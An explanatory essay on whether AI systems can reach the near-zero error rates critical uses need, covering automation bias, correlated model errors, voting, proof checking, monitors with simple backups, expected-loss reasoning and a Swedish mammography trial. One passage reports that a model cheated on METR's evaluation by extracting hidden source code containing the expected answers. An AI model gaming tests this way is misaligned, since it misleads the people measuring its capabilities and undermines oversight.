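Designers can try to make errors more visible. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 difficult cases, some of them with help from GPT-4. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. But they followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses, about the same as the 25.0% to 30.6% for radiologists who saw a diagnosis without the reasoning. This gives only weak support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find errors. Much of the gain probably came from cases in which the model was right. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses did worse, and when the first entry was wrong, they chose it 63% to 80% of the time.

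A direct warning has had some success. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors worked on six cases, three of them with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the researchers had planted these errors, and the other models may be less likely to flag natural ones, since language models tend to make the same mistakes.

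There is less evidence for asking the reviewer to judge first. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed 40 cases alone and then again with a model. No group saw the model's answer first, so the study cannot show whether the order protects against bad advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary clinical practice, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help. This suggests that doctors who also examine the patient themselves do not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show what they do when the chatbot is wrong. A first judgement can also mislead. In a study reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, the model worked from human readers' descriptions of the images,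 and the researchers warned that a reader's expertise could anchor the exchange as well as safeguard it.

Working out each answer before looking at the system's output also fails the break-even condition. In the running example, this takes at least 11 minutes per case, compared with 10 without the system. The system may still reduce errors as a second opinion, but it doesn't save time.

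## Ways to bring errors close to zero

Since checkers miss errors and checking every output can take longer than doing the work unaided, people using a system for critical work would rather have one that makes far fewer errors. To get the hypothetical system from 99% accuracy to one error in a million cases, its developers would have to prevent 9,999 of every 10,000 errors. Engineers have reached very low error rates on some tasks, but each method that worked depended on a condition that many critical uses do not meet.

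### Better models

The easiest method is to wait for a better model. Rabanser and colleagues found that 24 months of releases brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. One part of what they call reliability is consistency, meaning that an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. They ran each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, its score for that task is

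(2p − 1)²

and its outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both tests. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero wherever the developer allowed it, so most of this variation had other causes. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, although they handled tool failures well. However, the newest models were much less likely to break rules, for example by refunding a customer the wrong amount.

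These results come from two tests, each using one agent program. A language model judged the rule violations. Rabanser and colleagues also say that their choice of measures is partly subjective, and that agents may be less consistent at the temperature that gives the best accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. The objection is partly right, because under the formula an agent with accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. They accept the argument for a perfect model but reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Consistency alone doesn't bring errors close to zero, because a system that always gives the same wrong answers to the same 1% of cases has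 a perfect consistency score.

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks an agent can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. It fits a curve that relates this length to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

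Later models have much longer horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take a person eight hours or more, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

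Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it scored runs where the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are still weaker at tasks that require judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

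An agent can have a long 50% horizon but a very short horizon at the success rates critical uses need. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, and its odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles.

| Chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes |
| 99.99% | 1 second |

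The last two rows are extrapolations. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. If they double every four months, as in METR's recent trend, and the curve keeps its shape, the failure rate on a task of fixed length falls tenfold about every 15 months. A model that is 99% reliable on a task today would then have a successor that is 99.9999% reliable on it in about five years. This is the best case for waiting, but nobody has measured the curve at such high success rates, and errors with other causes, such as ambiguous instructions, may not decline at the same pace.

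### Finding and fixing faults

Programmers improve ordinary software by running it until it fails, repairing the cause and running it again. Butler and Finelli examined how far this can go, using data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. For one program, the results were:

| Repairs | Probability of failure per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
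| 6 | 0.0008 |

Failures were almost 1,300 times rarer after the sixth repair than after the first. But the target for a flight-control program, from the earlier section on testing, is a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the program's failure probabilities. On this line, each repair makes failures about four times rarer, and the program reaches the target after 23 repairs.

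Twenty-three repairs is not many, but the last faults take a very long time to find. A fault that causes one failure in N inputs takes N inputs to show up, on average. For the 23rd fault, N is about 10¹⁴, so finding it at a tenth of a second per input would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. If a program received only one input a minute and engineers could test it 1,000 times faster than that, finding the last fault in the first program would still take 42 years.

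The straight-line estimate is also optimistic. Each of the last three repairs in the table made failures only about 1.5 times rarer, and at that pace the program would need about 65 more repairs. The estimate assumes that every repair works and introduces no new fault.

That assumption is harder to defend for an AI model, which has no faulty line of code to correct. Developers usually fix a failure by training the model further on similar examples. This can change its answers to other inputs, so they have to repeat the old tests after each fix. Fixing failures is still a good way to remove common errors. In the hypothetical system, a fault that affects one case in 1,000 appears almost three times a day. A fault that affects one case in a million appears about once a year, and developers can fix it only if somebody notices it.

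### Three versions and a vote

Engineers can also accept that each component fails sometimes and combine several of them. Suppose that three versions of a program answer the same question, that each is wrong with probability p, and that the system follows the majority. It fails if exactly two versions are wrong or if all three are. If their errors are independent, the probability of failure is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

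Three versions with p = 1% would reduce the hypothetical system's 10,000 errors to about 298, and five would reduce them to about 10. With p equal to one in a million, as in Butler and Finelli's example, at least two of three versions fail together on about three in a trillion inputs. At one input per second, the chance of a failure in an hour is then about 10⁻⁸. If the three versions instead always fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help and that chance is 0.36%, more than 300,000 times higher.

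It is reasonable to assume that hardware components wear out independently, because engineers can put them in separate boxes with separate power supplies. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and a difficult part of a problem may mislead several teams. Knight and Leveson tested whether programs fail independently by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the average version failed on seven inputs in 10,000, and that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at 99% confidence, and other researchers confirmed this.

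Voting among three versions whose failures are partly correlated may still be much better than relying on one, but nobody can calculate how much better from their separate failure rates. Measuring joint failures directly requires the large samples described in earlier sections. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independence predicts about three joint failures in 10 billion hours. If joint failures actually happen once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years still has about a 92% chance of showing none. Engineers who took this result as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

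### Language models that fail together

Developers now use voting with language models, which often have similar training data and methods. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in pairs of models' text answers. If three versions of the hypothetical system had that correlation, a majority vote would leave about 2,600 to 7,700 errors per million cases instead of 298. The range is wide because the correlation between pairs does not determine how often all three are wrong at once.

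In some tests, a majority vote among models is less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but on average 87% of the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option. Voting gives no way to tell a shared mistake from a correct answer.

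The overlap can be even greater between closely related models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from different companies can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

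A system that chooses among several models' answers, whether by a vote or by sending each question to the most suitable model, cannot have an accuracy above 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured β for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Correlations between pairs of models would have predicted only a little over 2%, so a developer who measures only pairs will underestimate β.

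Some of those 17 failures may be mistakes in the answer key, which would also make every model look wrong. But a system that aims at one error in a million cases needs β below 0.0001%, so even one real shared failure among the 330 would suggest that β is far too high. In practice, developers do not even reach 1 − β. On a mix of easier questions, Chen's best model scored 92.3% and a perfect selector would have scored 96.7%. The programs Chen trained to choose the right model for each question scored barely higher than the best model alone.

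### A million steps without an error

The best result for voting comes from a task that researchers could divide into very small steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model with a 1% error rate per move would be expected to fail after about 100 moves.

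The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. The prompt contained the positions of the disks, the previous move and the overall strategy. The system kept drawing answers until one had k more votes than any other. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

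The table shows the resulting chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

| Required lead in votes (k) | 1% of calls wrong | 0.1% of calls wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 99.9999% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 100 or 1,000 times less likely, so the number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and their system completed the puzzle without an error. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about one error in 350,000 moves for the whole system, although single calls were wrong roughly once in 1,000.

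Voting worked because the model rarely repeated an error on the same move. In two runs on 10,000 sampled moves, it got no move wrong in both runs. To prevent repeated errors, the system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which often meant the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting, and the researchers do not know why a few moves were so much harder.

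If the model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one, extra votes make the right answer less likely to win. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. The right answer then wins 23% of the time if the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time if it needs a lead of ten. One such step among a million would be enough to ruin the result.

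The Towers of Hanoi is also an unusually suitable task. It has a known correct strategy, every move has the same form, and a program of a few lines can solve it without a language model, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They tested whether a model can carry out a plan, and left for future work the tasks in which it must also find the plan. A diagnosis has no known sequence of small steps that each have a right answer the model usually gives. For work that does have such steps, the experiment shows that a developer can build a system hundreds of times more reliable than the model inside it.

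### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof covers every case, including those that would never come up in a test. To use a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program then verifies that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If the checker accepts the proof, the statement is true in that formal system, whether a person or an unreliable AI model wrote the proof. Users only have to trust the checker, which is much smaller than the model and has been examined by many people.

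The guarantee covers only the written statement. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that deletes every item and returns an empty list also satisfies this statement. The programmer also has to prove that the output contains the same items as the input, and the checker gives no warning if they leave this out.

OpenAI's work in mathematics shows both the strength and the limits of such proofs. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for a proof checker, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026),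 so roughly 400 had none.

A proof checker rejects any argument that depends on a sign error. So either the three withdrawn papers had no complete checked proof of the affected result, or the error was outside the checked part, for example in the text or in the translation of the claim into formal language. In papers without machine-checked proofs, readers have to look for sign errors by hand.

A false proof that fails the check does no damage, but the checker does not make the model succeed more often. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, which means it made progress on fewer than one in ten. Using a checker this way is selective prediction with an almost perfect detector, which is possible because checking a formal proof is much easier than finding one.

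The same approach works for software when engineers can state exactly what a program must do. For example, they can prove that a railway interlocking never gives two trains conflicting routes, provided the signals and points behave as the proof assumes. Nobody can write such a statement for a program that detects pedestrians, because there is no formal definition of which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Engineers can prove narrower properties, such as that changing each pixel very slightly never changes the answer, but this does not show that the answer is correct.

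Experiments cannot show how much more reliable a critical system becomes with proof than with voting. Butler and Finelli point out that researchers can compare the two methods only on systems that fail often enough to observe, so for the strictest reliability targets the choice has to rest on reasoning or extrapolation.

### Narrow tasks and simple backups

When engineers cannot state or prove the right behaviour for a whole task, they can make the task smaller. An operator can limit the inputs to a specified range of conditions, or let the system abstain when its confidence is low. If there are few enough possible inputs, engineers can test them all. A controller that receives two sensor readings, each with 65,536 possible values, has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. At a million tests per second, a computer could test them all in 72 minutes, although it would also need a rule that gives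 the right answer for each. Engineers cannot do this for a system that classifies photographs, because there are far too many possible pictures.

If the task has to stay large, engineers can put a simple system next to the complex one. The complex system normally makes the decisions. A monitor checks whether the simple system could still bring the vehicle or machine to safety after each planned action. If it couldn't, the simple system takes over before that action happens. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the simple system thoroughly, but the complex system's failure rate can be much higher or even unknown.

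The Boeing 777 uses a version of this design. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the aircraft's two flight controllers. The normal controller is sophisticated software developed for the 777. The other uses the simpler control laws of the older Boeing 747, which by then had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha says that the aircraft should fly under the normal controller only in conditions where the older control laws can keep it stable. Neither controller uses machine learning, but the same design could include a learned component, and the safe-stop system that Zhao and colleagues suggest for autonomous cars is similar.

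The arithmetic is attractive. Suppose that ten of the hypothetical system's errors each year are dangerous, as in the first section. The monitor misses one dangerous error in 10,000, and the backup fails one time in 10,000 when it takes over. The expected number of accidents is then

10 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000) = 0.002 a year

or about one in 500 years. That is within the limit for SIL 2, although the system alone exceeds the limit for SIL 1 more than a hundredfold. About 30,000 tests without a failure would support each of the two figures, which is feasible for a simple system.

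These tests have to resemble the situations in which the complex system fails. If the monitor uses the same camera as the system it watches, fog may blind both at once, and a miss rate of one in 10,000 measured in clear weather will be far too low. The monitor also causes false alarms. A car that stops without reason on a fast road creates a new danger, so engineers cannot make the monitor as sensitive as possible.

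The design also needs an action that is safe whenever the complex system fails. A train can stop, and a chemical plant can usually shut down. A program that reads scans has no such action, because "no tumour" and "tumour" can both harm the patient if they are wrong. It can pass the scan to a doctor, but under HSE's figures for hazardous plants, a human backup would be assumed to fail at least one time in 100.

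## When an average is enough to decide

Hospitals have to decide whether to use programs that read scans, even though nobody knows how to bring such a program's errors close to zero. The usual way to choose between imperfect options is to compare their expected losses:

expected loss = number of cases × error rate × average loss per error

Suppose that each error of the hypothetical system costs 50 euros. With a million cases a year and an error rate of 1%, the expected annual loss is 500,000 euros. If people would make half as many errors but cost 2 million euros more a year in wages, the system is the better choice by 1.75 million euros. The operator can make this choice without knowing which 10,000 outputs are wrong.

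The forecast is also dependable if the errors are independent, because the actual loss will then be within about 10,000 euros of the expected loss in 95% of years. The operator can set the money aside and compensate anyone harmed by an error. This is the strongest case for relying on a headline accuracy figure, and it requires losses to be small, numerous, independent and reversible.

Card payments come close to meeting these conditions. The European Union normally requires online shoppers to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. A payment company may skip this step for payments it classifies as low-risk if its fraud rate is low enough. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the limits for card payments. The last column is the product of the first two.

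| Largest payment | Highest fraud rate allowed | Expected fraud on that payment |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents |

The European Banking Authority's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* explains that a company calculates one fraud rate for all its online card payments. A company with a rate of 0.10% can therefore skip strong customer authentication only for payments of up to 100 euros. The rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments over the past 90 days. Under *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the chapter of the regulation that defines the rate, fraud counts even if the company recovers the money, and auditors review the figures. Some fraudulent payments will still get through, but each loss is no larger than the payment, and customers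 have a good reason to report missing money.

### A more accurate system that loses more

Suppose a second system is 99.9% accurate and makes 1,000 errors a year, but one in 100 of those errors costs a million euros. The 990 ordinary errors cost 49,500 euros in total, and the other ten cost 10 million. The total is 20 times that of the first system, even though the second makes only a tenth as many errors.

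Expected loss still ranks the two systems correctly if the operator knows how severe the errors are, but a test may not reveal their severity. In 10,000 graded cases, the second system would make about ten errors, and there is a 90% chance that none would be costly. If none were, the testers would estimate the average loss per error at 50 euros, when it is about 10,050, and their forecast for the year would be 200 times too low. A separate error rate for each level of severity would help, and Pieces tried to give one for severe hallucinations, but estimating the rates of the worst errors takes the largest samples.

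Even a correct average can be a poor guide for someone who cannot survive a bad year. If the second system's operator starts each year with 15 million euros in reserve, it can pay the average loss of 10 million. But the system has about an 8% chance each year of making 15 or more of the costly errors, which gives the operator a 58% chance of going bankrupt within ten years. Someone killed by an error is in a similar position, since no number of correct outputs for other people makes up for their death.

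### Copies of one model

Independence matters just as much as severity. If the errors on any two cases have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is

c × √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where n is the number of cases, p the error rate and c the loss per error. For the first system, the expected loss is 500,000 euros whatever the correlation, but the spread around it changes enormously.

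| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the yearly loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | about €5,000 |
| 0.01 | about €500,000 |
| 1 | about €5 million |

In the last row, the system makes no errors in 99 years out of 100 and gets all million cases wrong in the remaining year, which costs 50 million euros.

Unlike employees, who each have their own bad habits, all copies of a model share the same faults. In May 2026, Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 cars because it could slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it, according to NHTSA (2026). The cars were in six cities, The Next Web (2026) reports. A storm could therefore expose every Waymo in a city to the fault at once. In July, Waymo reported another shared fault, which could cause its cars to enter freeway construction zones at speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

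Copying also makes repairs faster. Waymo took 12 days to send its school-bus correction to every affected car, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and nobody could retrain thousands of human drivers in that time. For the flooding fault, Waymo sent new maps and stricter weather limits before it had a final remedy. But a faulty update would spread just as quickly, and federal investigators are still asking whether the school-bus correction worked.

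Insurers rely on averages, so their view of shared faults is informative. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assesses AI risks against six conditions for insurance: losses should be random, independent, limited in size, unintentional and possible to estimate, and the premium should be affordable. By its assessment, false statements by an AI model meet all six. The failure of a model that many companies have built products on does not, because the losses are neither independent nor limited, and a premium that covered them would cost more than customers would pay. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could bear a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims after one AI provider's error (The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*).

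Insurers' willingness to cover ordinary AI errors is weaker evidence that anyone knows how often those errors happen. Leung and colleagues based their assessment on insurers' public materials, and none of the AI policies they examined has a published claims history.

*AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that AI should meet a stricter standard than any earlier technology because society will depend on it more. One of its examples is the potato, which seemed perfect for Ireland until blight destroyed the crop. This is a good argument for keeping alternatives, such as other crops or, for AI, other models and trained staff. It is a less convincing argument for holding every product to the stricter standard, since a product with an independent fallback can be safe with a modest error rate.

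### People as the alternative

Employers often haven't measured the error rate of the people whose work an AI system would take over. If they demand near-perfection only from the AI, they may keep the worse option. Breast screening is one of the few areas with good figures for people. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Germany's national programme detected only 70% to 72% of cancers from 2011 to 2016, even though two doctors read every mammogram. If an AI system had to find 99% of cancers before it could be used, patients would be left with readers who miss more than a quarter of them.

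RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes how Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated the number of lives lost by waiting for safer autonomous vehicles. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios they examined.

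These results come from a model that assumes the cars learn from the miles they drive. Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably when they were somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND had earlier calculated that detecting a 20% advantage takes about 11 billion miles of driving. A 10% advantage takes even more, so nobody could have confirmed in 2020 that the cars in the first scenario were safer.

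The 2022 essay *Humans are very reliable agents* argues that people are a much tougher standard than the comparison suggests. It starts from the American rate of about one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, only about one decision in 10 billion is fatal. It applies the same reasoning to cosmetic surgery, where about one healthy patient in 300,000 dies. If a surgeon has 200 chances per operation to kill the patient, a fatal mistake happens about once in 60 million chances.

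These numbers are compatible with the HSE's advice to assume that a person fails to take the correct action at least one time in 100, because the two figures measure different things. As readers of the essay pointed out, drivers make many wrong decisions but correct most of them with the next one, and engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars so that mistakes are less likely to cause harm. The number of decisions per mile is also a guess. If it were ten instead of 100, drivers would look ten times less reliable with the same number of deaths.

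It is misleading to compare a model's errors per output with people's deaths per decision. A fair comparison counts the same harm for both, with all the usual safeguards in place. Waymo's record allows this comparison for injuries, and the machine does better than people. The essay is still right that an AI system can be more accurate than a person at each step and yet cause more disasters, if it doesn't detect and correct its mistakes as a person would.

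### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial can compare two methods fairly without locating any errors. Researchers assign patients to the new method at random, so the two groups are alike on average, and then count the outcomes in each. Those outcomes include the effects of the program's mistakes, whether doctors correct them or miss them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the main result of such a trial, which involved about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard method. In the other, an AI program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score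 of 10. The program also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that did not find them and the next one, or within two years of the last. They record misses without anyone having to recognise them at the time. The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

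| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference between 80.5% and 73.8% is statistically significant, but the 12% reduction in interval cancers is not, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse on this measure, and 18% is just inside that margin. They could therefore conclude that AI-supported reading was not much worse at preventing interval cancers, and it reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

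A headline accuracy figure would not have shown any of this. Accuracy calculated from the percentages in the table is about 98.4% with AI and 98.3% without it.

The higher detection rate also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards as interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Interval cancers are still only an indirect measure of deaths, which matter most to patients.

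Cancer screening is a critical use because a missed cancer can kill, but an average is still a sound basis for the decision. Both methods do the same kind of harm when they miss a cancer, and the trial compared how often each one does. The hospital doesn't have to know which women have a missed cancer to see that the method with AI is at least a reasonable choice. The limitation still matters to the women themselves, because screening with AI missed about one cancer in five and the average doesn't show whose.

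The result applies to radiologists working with version 1.7 of Transpara in the Swedish programme, not to the software working alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Updated software would therefore send different mammograms to a second radiologist. The trial was also too small to reveal very rare faults. A fault affecting one examination in a million had only about a 5% chance of appearing among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group.

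### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Developers must declare this level and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use (European Commission's *Article 15*). This duty has not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies it from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

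Article 15 does not require evidence of the error rate in use. A developer could declare a figure from a test set, and the European Commission's *Recital 74*, which explains the article's purpose, mentions only the "expected" level of performance. The article does require consistent performance throughout a system's life, which is hard to show without measuring it in use. But it sets no method or maximum error rate. Article 72 separately requires developers to collect data on performance after a system goes on sale.

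Under the 2026 regulation, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components in aviation. This provision binds the Commission, not aircraft manufacturers, and does not itself require anyone to measure an error rate in use. For machinery, the Commission's future rules must also reflect Article 72. The payment rule is stricter about evidence than either Article 15 or the aviation provision, since a company that wants to skip an identity check on a 100-euro purchase must keep measuring its fraud rate and have the figures audited.
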